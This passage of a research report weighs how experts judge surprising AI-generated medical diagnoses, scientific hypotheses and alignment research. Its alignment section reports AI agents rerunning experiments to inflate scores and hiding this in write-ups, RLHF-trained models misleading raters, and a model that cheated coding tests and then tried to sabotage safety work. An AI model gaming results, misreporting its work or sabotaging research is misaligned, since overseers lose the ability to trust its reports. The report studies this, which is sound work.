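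For language models, the evidence is harder to interpret because doctors choose what to ask. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, half of them with access to a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access. Either the physicians with access rejected correct answers or they never got them from the model, and the scores don't show which.

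Pesapane recommends that radiologists read the image themselves before they see the AI's reading. This should protect them from false reassurance, since they will already have searched the image. It could also make them more attached to their first opinion, and so more likely to reject an AI finding that is surprising but correct. Taib's experiment did not test this order. The six-radiologist study suggests that both risks are real.

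### Pooled diagnoses

Another way to avoid the problem is to combine the person's and the machine's answers mechanically, so that the person doesn't have to accept or reject the machine's. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a study by Nikolas Zöller and colleagues that did this with more than 2,100 written medical cases. The team used over 40,000 diagnoses from doctors and five language models to simulate different kinds of groups.

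Groups of only AI models outperformed 85% of the individual doctors. Mixed groups did better still, and adding even one model to a group of doctors, or one doctor to a group of models, improved the results. This was because doctors and models tended to make different mistakes, and a doctor often knew the answer when the models failed.

The improvement was particularly large for open-ended questions, because a doctor and an AI are less likely to agree on a wrong answer when there are many possible wrong answers. Suppose each is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent. On a yes-or-no question, they agree on the right answer in 36% of cases and on the wrong one in 16%, so an answer they share is right 69% of the time. If there are 20 equally likely wrong diagnoses, they agree on a wrong one in only 0.8% of cases, and a shared answer is right 98% of the time.

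Human and AI errors sometimes overlap. In a Dutch mammography study where an AI read some examinations alone and passed others to radiologists, radiologists also made more mistakes on the examinations the AI was uncertain about (Allegretto, in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*). Dividing the work still cut the radiologists' workload by 38% without changing the number of cancers found.

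Pooling answers from doctors and a model can still lead to rejecting a correct but surprising finding. If the model is right and five doctors agree on a different answer, a majority vote discards the correct one, just as a sceptical expert would. Giving the model more weight would keep that answer, but also more of the model's lone mistakes. Choosing the weight requires a record of how often the model has been right when everyone else disagreed with it.

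## How scientists judge research hypotheses written by AI

Scientists who reject an AI-written hypothesis usually don't learn whether they were right, because nobody goes on to test it, whereas a doctor who overrules an AI may find out a year later that the patient had cancer. Researchers have collected tens of thousands of scientists' ratings of such hypotheses, but very few of the hypotheses also have test results.

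### What scientists said they would pursue

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contains by far the largest collection of these judgments. The team contacted the scientists who wrote 121,640 preprints (papers posted online before peer review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A language model extracted the puzzle each paper addressed and the background to it, leaving out the paper's own hypotheses. Then 26 other language models proposed hypotheses.

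Each author received five of these hypotheses, chosen to differ from one another as much as possible, and knew that an AI had written them. They rated each one's novelty, feasibility and probability of being true on scales from 1 to 9, and how willing they would be to pursue it. In all, 6,749 scientists took part. After removing careless answers, the team had 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 of them.

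The study measured surprise and acceptance, but not whether the hypotheses were correct. The probability rating shows how surprising a hypothesis was, and stated willingness to pursue it is a form of acceptance. The table shows how willingness changed when the same scientist compared two hypotheses that differed in a single respect.

| Difference between the two hypotheses | Change in willingness to pursue |
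|---|---|
| One point more probable | +0.31 |
| One point more feasible | +0.13 |
| One point more novel | +0.12 |
| 0.1 closer to the scientist's own hypotheses in meaning | +0.13 |

The last row shows text similarity, where 1 means identical. Medical scientists were 0.23 points more willing than social scientists. The team reports this difference as about 8%, so a typical willingness score was around 3.

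Suppose a scientist rates one hypothesis 7 for probability and 4 for novelty, and another 4 for probability and 7 for novelty. If the two are otherwise alike, she will be about 0.6 points less willing to pursue the second, because it seems less likely to be true. When two hypotheses seem equally probable, she prefers the more novel one. The evaluators in Boudreau's grant competition, by contrast, marked novel proposals down.

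Scientists rated hypotheses that were 0.1 more similar to their own ideas about 0.34 points higher for probability and 0.23 higher for feasibility, but 0.32 lower for novelty. Weighting these differences by the figures in the table and adding the direct effect of similarity gives a total gain of about 0.23 in willingness. More than half of that gain remains when the three ratings are equal, so scientists preferred ideas like their own for some reason beyond thinking them more probable.

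Senior scientists were less willing than junior ones to pursue the AI hypotheses, even though they rated them no lower on novelty, feasibility or probability. Willingness was 0.16 points lower among the most cited scientists in a field than among the least cited, or roughly 6% of a typical score. Most of this gap came from social science. When Bao and colleagues let the gap vary by field, it was about 0.51 points in social science, 0.12 in medicine, 0.07 in chemistry and 0.06 in biology. Senior scientists may distrust AI, or they may have more ideas of their own waiting. We can't tell which from the survey, because nobody rated human-written hypotheses for comparison and all the scientists knew the hypotheses came from AI.

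### A preference is not yet an error

The survey shows that scientists prefer probable and familiar hypotheses, but it doesn't show that they are wrong to, because nobody tested the hypotheses. Whether they give probability too much weight depends on how many of the low-rated hypotheses are true and how valuable each would be, which the survey didn't measure.

The preference for familiar ideas may also have explanations other than bias. The puzzles came from papers that the scientists had already finished, so they often already had data on hypotheses close to their own. They may have called these hypotheses probable because they had seen the data support them. They were also more likely to have the equipment and skills to pursue them, which could explain why they were still more willing to pursue a familiar hypothesis than an unfamiliar one with the same rating.

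Scientists never got to judge some surprising hypotheses, because the models didn't propose them. Bao and colleagues counted how often a paper's authors, or a model given the same puzzle, predicted that an expected effect would be absent, for example that a drug would make no difference to a disease. Authors predicted this in only 0.8% of papers, and every model predicted it much less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the authors had predicted no effect, none of the models did.

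The team suspects that this omission and scientists' taste for familiar ideas will reinforce each other. In 39 million papers from medicine and social science, the share of abstracts without any statement of "no effect" had been falling, but it rose after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The analysis covers only abstracts and doesn't identify which authors used AI to choose their hypotheses, so other changes in research could have caused the rise.

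### AI ideas before and after someone carried them out

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), a smaller study, did measure outcomes, by having 43 researchers carry out research ideas in natural language processing (NLP), the field that studies how computers handle text. Each researcher chose a topic and was randomly assigned an idea from it, without being told whether a person or a model had written it. They spent an average of 103 hours carrying out the idea and writing a short paper. Experts wrote 19 of the ideas, and a program built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, wrote the other 24.

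In an earlier study, experts scored the ideas from 1 to 10 without knowing their source. In the new study, 58 reviewers scored the finished projects, also without knowing the source. The figures below are averages.

| | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
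| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas led on all four measures before anyone had run an experiment and trailed on all four afterwards, although with 43 projects the final differences could be due to chance. Scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas on every measure.

The effectiveness row is the most informative because the first score was a prediction and the second was given after the results were known. The experts expected the AI ideas to work better than the human ones by more than a point, but the AI ideas did not work better. A laboratory that chose its projects by the first scores would have favoured the AI ideas without getting better results.

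This supports the view that experts accept too many appealing but wrong ideas, but it is evidence against the explanation that they accept them because the ideas match their existing beliefs. The experts found the AI ideas more novel than the human ones and still expected them to work better.

Si and colleagues looked for reasons in the reviewers' comments. Experts who read only the proposal often assumed the method would work and scored the idea accordingly. One reviewer wrote that a proposal would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed a significant improvement. Reviewers of the finished projects could see the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons, weak measurements and high computing costs that the earlier experts had rarely mentioned.

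Some AI proposals also included plans that proved impractical. Reviewers liked one partly because it called for native speakers of several languages to judge the output. The researcher who carried it out used a language model instead to save time and money, and a reviewer then criticised the lack of human judges. Six AI ideas lost a planned human evaluation in this way, while no human idea did. Leaving out those six didn't change the study's conclusions.

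The second scores reflect more than whether the ideas were correct. Reviewers' novelty ratings for AI ideas fell by a point, even though poor results don't make an idea less novel. The second group may have spotted earlier work that the first group missed, or the poor results may have lowered their opinion of everything else, as unwelcome results did with Mahoney's referees. All the ideas were about prompting language models, and AI-written hypotheses in chemistry or medicine might hold up better or worse.

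### Predicting which of two ideas will work

If experts' scores barely predict how an idea will turn out, this may be because the task is nearly impossible. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* by asking people and a model to choose between two ideas at a time.

The researchers took the pairs of ideas from published AI papers that had compared two methods on at least three standard tests, and counted the idea that won on more tests as the better one. They described each idea without its results. They collected 6,000 older pairs for training and 1,585 newer ones for testing, then trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to predict the winner and gave it a program that searched earlier papers.

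The human comparison used 45 of the test pairs, all from NLP. Twenty-five researchers, five for each of five topics, spent about nine minutes on each prediction.

| Who predicted | Pairs predicted correctly (of 45) |
|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 22 (48.9%) |
| Best expert on each topic, chosen afterwards | 27 (60.0%) |
| Trained model | 29 (64.4%) |

The experts did no better than chance. Most of their mistakes look like noise rather than a strong shared bias. Each expert agreed with the majority of their group 75% of the time, compared with the 69% expected if five people tossed coins. Wen and colleagues do report one shared weakness, that people often favored mathematically complex ideas that didn't work.

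The model's lead over the experts is only seven pairs, which could be luck. These pairs were also harder than most, since the model reached 77% on the full test set, which includes computer vision and robotics. No experts attempted the rest, so we don't know how large the model's lead would have been on those. Every pair came from a published paper, so the test leaves out ideas that researchers never pursued.

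Without the special training, GPT-4.1 scored 51.9%, and OpenAI's o3 did about as well. These scores are a little better than they sound, because the team marked an answer wrong if the model changed it when the two ideas swapped places, so random guessing each time would have scored 25%. Even so, most of the improvement came from the training.

The team also tested the model on 33 comparisons between ideas that Si's participants had carried out, none of which had appeared online. It got 21 right (63.6%), a score that random guessing would match or beat about one time in twelve. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a larger collection of 11,488 pairs from 724 public leaderboards, meant for training much smaller models for the same task.

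### Hypotheses that experts found too obvious

Experts don't always prefer familiar hypotheses. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, Marini and colleagues, 2026) describes ExperiGen, a program that proposes a hypothesis, tests it on existing data and revises it based on the result. The team ran it on data from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. It found, for example, that the first people to reply change the poster's mind about twice as often as later ones (19.9% against 9.5%).

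Five professors reviewed 25 of its hypotheses about persuasion and the analysis behind each. They rated 88% as novel and recommended pursuing 76% (70% according to the paper's abstract). When they rejected a hypothesis, they objected that the effect was too intuitive, not that the method was bad. One reviewer called a finding "genuinely surprising" and said they would not have predicted it from earlier research.

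The belief-fit view predicts the opposite, but unlike the scientists in Bao's survey, the professors saw statistical support for every hypothesis, so a surprising one no longer looked unlikely to be right. Editors and reviewers likewise seem to welcome surprising papers more readily than surprising proposals.

Turning down the obvious also makes sense for someone who wants to learn from a test. If a test will settle the matter, the expected information from it, in bits, is

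−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

where p is the probability that the hypothesis is true. A hypothesis with an even chance yields 1 bit. One that is 95% likely yields only 0.29 bits, exactly the same as one that is 5% likely. A scientist who cared only about information would reject both extremes and put her effort into the middle. Most scientists also want the hypothesis to be true, since a confirmed effect is easier to publish or turn into a drug, and this would push them toward the probable end, as in Bao's survey.

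The ExperiGen result is weak evidence, however, because it rests on 25 reviews by five professors, and nobody ran new experiments on the hypotheses they accepted or declined. Sengupta and colleagues did work with a consumer brand to test a different hypothesis, that centred web forms with a soft shadow attract more sign-ups. The new design brought in 15,100 sign-ups, compared with 3,400 for the old one. But the professors had reviewed only the hypotheses about persuasion, so this test can't show whether their judgements were right.

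### The same scientist, three weeks later

An expert can also reject a true hypothesis just because she is in a harsh mood that day. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers at Duke University rate seven ideas on each of two occasions, typically about three weeks apart. Six of the ideas each time came from an AI. The seventh, written by a person, was the same both times, and the researchers didn't know they would see it again.

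Overall ratings of the repeated idea had a reliability of 0.59, where 0 means no consistency and 1 means perfect consistency. The typical error in a single rating was about 1.6 points out of 10, so a person's rating had to change by about 4.4 points before the team could be confident that their opinion had changed.

Individual ratings fluctuated, but the evidence for an overall shift is weaker, so "drift" may be the wrong word. The average rating rose by 0.44 points, but the rise wasn't statistically significant, and neither were the changes in the weight that researchers gave to originality, clarity and other qualities.

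Such noise limits what any expert filter can achieve. If the errors in a rating have nothing to do with whether the hypothesis is true, the correlation between the two can't exceed the square root of the reliability:

√0.59 ≈ 0.77

The real limit could be lower, because each researcher had a different repeated idea. Part of the apparent consistency may therefore come from some researchers always giving higher marks than others, which doesn't help anyone choose between hypotheses.

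Noise in a scientist's ratings can make her reject true hypotheses and accept false ones even if she has no bias. Suppose her settled opinions separate true from false hypotheses with a d′ of 2. With a threshold midway between the two groups, she would reject 16% of the true hypotheses and accept 16% of the false ones. If her ratings have a reliability of 0.59 within each group, her d′ falls to about 1.5 and both error rates rise to 22%. Averaging two ratings of each hypothesis would remove some of the added errors, but not mistakes she makes both times.

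The second half of the experiment tested an AI judge that Zhang and colleagues had adjusted after the first round to match the researchers' ratings. The judge picked the AI ideas for the second round, and they scored 0.29 points higher than the first batch. But the unchanged idea's score also rose, by 0.44 points, so the team concluded that the adjustment had produced no lasting gain. Corrected for that rise, the difference was −0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.77 to 0.45, so a modest improvement is still possible.

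### AI judges

A laboratory with too many hypotheses might use an AI model to screen them first. Bao and colleagues tried this with three models, giving them the same instructions and scales as the scientists. No model's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any measure. Unstable human ratings alone can't explain correlations that low.

The models scored too leniently, placing nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale, while the scientists gave weak ideas very low marks. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores barely helped. They also rated AI-written hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own, by 7.30 to 6.20 for DeepSeek R1 and by 6.67 to 4.36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A model that scores this way would screen out almost no AI-generated hypotheses before they reached a laboratory.

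The models did somewhat better when they compared two hypotheses directly than when they scored each one separately. In direct comparisons, they agreed with the scientists on 53% to 61% of pairs, but their choices changed when the team reworded the question without changing its meaning. All of these models are much less capable than current ones, and nobody has yet repeated the test with newer models at this scale.

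The team had more success when it trained a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, on the scientists' preferences. Given two biology hypotheses, the model correctly predicted which one a scientist would call more novel 69% of the time, more feasible 62% and more probable 67%. Independent reviewers of the same conference papers agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time, but this is only a loose comparison because they judged finished papers, mostly by different criteria.

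This model learns scientists' opinions, including their mistakes. If scientists underrate a certain kind of true hypothesis, a model that copies their judgments perfectly will underrate it too, and across far more hypotheses than any person could read. Wen's model learned from experimental results instead, so it could in principle identify true ideas that experts dismiss. However, it has so far learned only from ideas that somebody thought worth trying and publishing.

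### Laboratory tests of AI hypotheses

Several teams have tested AI hypotheses in the laboratory. The closest comparison between an expert's picks and an AI's is still the liver fibrosis experiment, in which Gary Peltz's two choices failed and two of Co-Scientist's three worked. *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Cui and colleagues, 2025), the full account of the experiment, explains why he chose his two targets. Drugs that block one of them, an enzyme called EZH2, had already reduced liver scarring in two kinds of mouse experiment. The other interacts with proteins that are active in scarred livers.

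Peltz's reasons were sensible, so he had, in effect, accepted two plausible but wrong ideas of his own. One of the AI's three targets also failed, and the drug that blocked it was toxic to the liver cells. The team tested the other two targets with four drugs, including the approved cancer drug vorinostat, and all four reduced scarring.

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes further successes. In the search for drugs against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, experts screened the system's suggestions before any were tested in the laboratory. This is a reasonable way to find a drug, but it can't show whether the suggestions they rejected would have worked. The paper also reports that experts preferred Co-Scientist's hypotheses to those of three other AI systems on 11 research problems, but again the hypotheses they liked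 least were not tested.

Other tests report a success rate for the AI but not for the experts. In *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models*, GPT-4 suggested pairs of approved non-cancer drugs that might work together to attack breast cancer cells while sparing healthy ones. Three of the first 12 pairs worked together better than the known combinations used for comparison. After receiving the results, GPT-4 proposed four more pairs, and three of those had positive synergy scores. The second round used an easier standard, so the results don't show that GPT-4 improved.

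*When AI Does Science* (2025) checked hypotheses about radiation biology from an AI system called KOSMOS. All seemed biologically reasonable, but at least two did not hold up. An expert who relied on plausibility would probably have accepted those two.

No published study appears to have taken AI hypotheses that experts considered improbable, tested them in a laboratory and counted how many were true. Without such a study, nobody can say how often scientists reject correct AI hypotheses because they are surprising.

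Si's study comes closest to answering this report's question. The team assigned ideas at random, so people carried out ideas with poor scores as well as good ones. In most cases, the scores experts gave before an idea was carried out were only weakly related to the scores given afterwards, and AI ideas that had seemed more exciting beforehand even tended to seem less exciting afterwards. This suggests that the low-rated ideas were not much worse than the others. But with only 24 AI ideas, a true correlation of 0.4 could easily look like zero. The experts also scored how good each idea was without stating how probable they thought it was.

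Carrying out 50 rejected ideas at the pace of Si's participants would take about 5,000 hours of skilled work, and biology experiments would often take longer. Bao's team already has thousands of AI hypotheses, each with a probability assigned by a scientist, but someone would still have to pay a laboratory to test those with the lowest probabilities.

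## What this means for alignment research done with AI

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. AI systems now do some of this research, and people have to decide which of their results to believe. Many of these results are as hard to test as the hypotheses that scientists rated without learning the outcome. Misjudging a result may also do more harm here, because developers use alignment research to decide whether a system is safe to release.

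### From proofs to conceptual arguments

Alignment researchers produce several kinds of output, and expert opinion matters much more for some than for others.

| Output | Example | How people check it | What they still have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | A small network never gives a certain output for any input in a given range | A program checks each step | Whether the theorem says anything useful about real systems |
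| Experiment | Training a model on bad code makes it behave badly elsewhere | Another team reruns it | Which questions to ask the model, and which answers count as bad |
| Interpretation of a model's internals | This neuron detects French text | Researchers predict when the neuron will fire, or switch it off | Whether another description fits as well |
| Conceptual argument | A capable enough model would hide its goals during testing | Experts read it and argue about it | Almost everything |

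Specialists could quickly accept the refutation of the 3SUM and shortest-paths hypotheses because a checked proof leaves little room for opinion. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that a proof checker either verifies a result or returns a detailed error within seconds. By contrast, there may be no way to test an argument about very capable models until someone has built such a model.

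If experts tend to reject correct findings that surprise them, they will reject few correct proofs but perhaps many correct conceptual arguments. Unfortunately, nobody can count how many conceptual arguments are lost this way.

### How much of the research AI does

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks from its researchers that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the heaviest users spent $23,000 a day on coding agents. These figures cover AI research in general, and OpenAI doesn't give separate ones for alignment.

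AI may also be shortening the time available for checking. Cotra (2026) concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, based on an investigation by the evaluation group METR, that Anthropic's models are probably already improving twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the research. If alignment research has to keep up with that pace, people will be tempted to accept its results after a quick read.

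A quick read would have been misleading in a test by the research group Epoch AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the group gave two models 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a better way to train language models. Epoch compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

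Both models' write-ups made the results look better than they were. The models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a good score, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. If a useless method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will beat the average by about 1.5 points. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described the methods in detail but barely mentioned the existing work those methods were based on. A reader who saw only the write-up would find a plausible method with a good score, and would have to go through the logs to find out that it didn't work.

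### Two papers that the original authors rejected

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions that people had already answered in unpublished papers. One, from the UK AI Security Institute, was about how to control the personas that language models adopt, which is close to alignment research. The other was about detecting changes in a model's input data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

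Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave the personas paper a 2 and the other a 1, and rejected both. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, found its experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen objected that the other agent had tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no signal could work.

An author may be a poor judge of an unexpected answer to her own question. After spending months on one approach, she might prefer it to the agent's, as *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* acknowledges. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers. They might have rejected a sound answer if an agent had found it by a method they thought hopeless.

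The reviewers probably didn't reject correct findings here because they were surprising. Their main objections were to hand-picked examples and to conclusions that went far beyond the evidence, which are faults even when the conclusions are correct. The agents' own AI reviewer, which saw only the finished papers, raised many of the same problems and didn't recommend acceptance in any of about fifteen rounds. The human reviewers also noted one unexpected result as counterintuitive and potentially interesting, the personas agent's finding that training a model on only the style of harmful answers did not make it misbehave more widely.

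Still, two weak papers can't show how often such judges would reject a strong one. The AI reviewer's verdicts don't help either, because a reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts.

The agents may have rejected good ideas themselves before any expert saw them. They started with their most ambitious hypotheses, tested them on small or artificial data sets, and dropped them when the results were poor. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Suppose a hypothesis has a 30% chance of being true, and a small test would detect a real effect 30% of the time and give a false positive 5% of the time. A negative result should lower the probability only to 24%, which is little reason to drop the hypothesis. An expert who sees only the final paper can't know what the agent discarded.

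### A surprising result that experts accepted

Surprising claims can be accepted in alignment research when other people can rerun the experiment. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant gave users code with security holes and didn't tell them. The model then began to misbehave on subjects unrelated to code, for instance by giving malicious advice and praising Nazis.

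Before publishing, the team showed researchers a list of possible experimental results, including the real one, and asked how surprising each would be. Evans, one of the paper's authors, confirms in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* that the respondents did not expect the real result. He also knows of no theory that had predicted it. The survey is a rare record of experts' surprise from before they knew the answer, but Evans calls it "little", and the finding came from people rather than an AI.

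Experts didn't dismiss the result. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic soon found the same effect in other models, and Anthropic's version used training much closer to what the company does in practice. The original team had also run controls that made the result easier to believe. The misbehaviour disappeared when they removed the security holes from the code, and mostly disappeared when the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps for a class.

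Later experiments give conflicting results on how general the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, while *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports it in all four of its models on each of three data sets. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on medical or sports data gave misaligned answers 27% of the time, and those trained on financial data did so 35% of the time.

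Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure misalignment, so rerunning an experiment doesn't resolve it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the measured rate depends on who or what judges the answers, how bad an answer has to be to count, and which questions the researchers ask. Some apparent misbehaviour may also just be a damaged model failing to answer properly.

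*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a difference in the length of the training responses mainly explained why a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once. When the researchers removed that difference, they could make the model misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. The quick cure would have been reassuring, and the original experiment could be rerun with the same result, so replication alone would not have exposed this plausible error.

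The experts who accepted emergent misalignment were right that it can happen, but we can't infer from one famous success how often experts accept surprising findings that are correct.

### Whether single neurons make sense

Interpretations of a model's internals are harder to settle. Most interpretability researchers have believed that individual neurons in a language model are hard to understand because each one mixes unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network can store more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. Researchers have therefore built tools that look for meaningful combinations of neurons.

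In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued the opposite in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if their positive and negative activations are treated separately. In November, Anthropic researchers reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time.

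These claims support each other but are different. A neuron could respond to French in one document and to legal language in another without ever contributing both at once. Such a neuron would be consistent with Anthropic's finding and still have two functions. If a neuron's output went up for French and down for legal language, Cammarata's method would count two halves with one function each, while the standard view would count one mixed neuron. Part of the dispute is about what should count as understanding a neuron, which no experiment can decide.

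*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) also found neurons that looked simpler than they were. In BERT, an older language model, these neurons seemed to represent one clear concept in one collection of text and a different concept in another. Someone who had checked only one collection would have accepted a simple but wrong description. A good test of Cammarata's claim would use each neuron's description to predict its activity on new kinds of text, then change that activity and see whether the model's output changes as expected.

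Nobody seems to have asked specialists how likely they thought the claim was before they saw the evidence. The claim contradicts the standard view, so many were probably surprised, but we can't measure how surprised they were or say whether those who still doubt it are wrong.

### The dispute over vetting AI alignment work

People disagree about whether experts could check alignment research if AI did most of it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?*, thinks there is a real chance of doing it safely, though it could easily fail. His hope rests on starting with the work that is easier to check:

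1. Experts can evaluate experiments in alignment roughly as well as they evaluate other experimental science.
2. AI systems can therefore do a great deal of experimental work under human supervision.
3. Some of that work will produce better ways to supervise AI, such as tools for reading a model's internals and tests of whether it gives honest judgements.
4. People can use those methods to decide when to trust AI on conceptual questions that they can't check directly.

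The step from experiments to conceptual questions is the weakest. A model that reports its experiments honestly might still argue badly about systems that don't exist yet, and the experiments might not reveal the flaws in its arguments.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, had made the pessimistic case a few months earlier in *The Case Against AI Control Research*. Control research looks for ways to get useful work safely from an AI that may be trying to deceive its users. Wentworth thinks a more likely path to disaster is an AI that produces "slop", meaning work that looks good but doesn't solve the problem, without intending to deceive anyone. In this scenario, developers can't tell that the work fails, believe they know how to align a much more powerful system, and build it.

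How worrying this is depends on how well experts tell good arguments from bad ones. Suppose 5% of AI-written arguments are sound and useful, and experts accept 80% of those. If they also accept 40% of the rest, only about one in ten accepted arguments will be sound and useful. If they accept 5% of the rest, nearly half will be.

One reply is that judging work is easier than producing it. Jan Leike gave this as a reason for optimism in 2022, when he led alignment research at OpenAI. It is clearly true for a proof that a computer can check, but less clearly for research ideas, since the experts who tried to predict which of two AI methods would work did no better than chance. But those experts had to guess before anyone ran the experiments, whereas a reviewer of finished work can look for errors and ask an AI to look too.

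Carlsmith also argues that, besides judging a system's output, experts can study how the system produces that output and how it behaves on questions whose answers they know. Wentworth's worry would still apply if the system did well on those questions because they were easier.

Laboratories could use AI to screen the work, but some AI judges have been far too generous. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 1,099 research proposals from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and removed the results. They asked 12 models whether each proposal's experiments could properly test its hypothesis, then compared the answers with the soundness scores the conference's reviewers gave the full papers. They then repeated the test, telling the models to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong. The last two columns are calculated from the averages across models.

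| Instructions | Sound proposals passed | Weak proposals passed | Discrimination, d′ | Threshold, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.8% | 74.0% | 0.75 | −1.02 |
| Strict | 36.2% | 19.9% | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The strict instructions made the models reject more proposals, both sound and weak, without making them any better at telling the two apart. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best balance under strict instructions, but its d′, a measure of that ability, fell from 1.33 to 1.01. Newer models may do better. The reviewers' scores are also only opinions about soundness, but the models were nearly as lenient when Ho's team compared them with 327 judgements by researchers who saw only the proposals. On average, the models passed 65% of the proposals those researchers had called unsound.

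### Training for approval

Training can make the problem of plausible errors worse. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that human raters approve of. After this training, people who had three to ten minutes to judge each answer approved of more answers, but the answers were not correct more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about a text and 18 points on programming problems.

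Those models were small, and the people judging them had little time. But models that millions of people use can also learn to please their raters in ways that developers don't want. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users, and said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

Developers also train models on tasks that a program can score, such as writing code that passes tests. This removes the human rater, but a model can learn to cheat the program instead. In Anthropic's version of the emergent misalignment experiment, described by 80,000 Hours, a Claude model learned to cheat on coding tasks during training and then misbehaved more widely. When Anthropic's researchers had it help with real safety research, it tried to sabotage the work. Wentworth may be right that slop is the more common danger, but experts who vet AI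 alignment work may also have to look for errors that a model made deliberately.

### What each mistake costs

An expert who believes a false claim that a system is safe makes the same mistake as one who dismisses a true warning that it isn't. The more harm a missed danger could do, the more evidence experts should require before accepting that a system is safe, and the less they should require before taking a warning seriously.

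Suppose one system in ten has a dangerous hidden flaw, and releasing a flawed system does 100 times as much harm as needlessly delaying a safe one. By the rule used earlier, a developer should accept a claim of safety only if the evidence has a likelihood ratio above

(0.1 / 0.9) × 100 ≈ 11

and should hold the system back after a warning if the evidence for the flaw has a likelihood ratio above

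(0.9 / 0.1) × (1 / 100) = 0.09

These are the same threshold, since 0.09 is about 1/11. At these costs, a developer should delay the release even if the evidence is somewhat against the warning.

The same reasoning applies to surprising warnings. If an expert gives a warning a 2% chance of being true, and missing a true one would do 100 times as much harm as a wasted investigation, she should investigate whenever the likelihood ratio is above 0.49. But a laboratory that receives 500 warnings and can investigate only 20 has to choose those where the probability, the possible harm and the chance of learning something are high relative to the work required.

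Assumptions that nobody thinks to question can give researchers false reassurance. Anthropic trains "helpful-only" models to answer even harmful requests, so that it can find out how dangerous a model would be without safeguards. According to Evans, some of these models turned out to have malicious tendencies of their own, which Anthropic had neither intended nor noticed while using them to develop other models. It had seemed natural to assume that a helpful-only model would just do what people asked.

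Dismissing a useful method usually does less harm than dismissing a true warning, because someone else may rediscover the method. Accepting a useless method may waste only a few weeks' work, unless developers go on to rely on it. Suppose an AI proposes a new way to detect lies in a model's internal activity. A laboratory can reasonably try it on a small model even if it has only a 5% chance of working, but should demand far stronger evidence before using it to decide that a system is honest. Researchers should ask experts separately whether a method is worth trying and whether the evidence is strong enough to rely on it, which nobody did with the dementia rules.

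### Recording predictions and hiding the source

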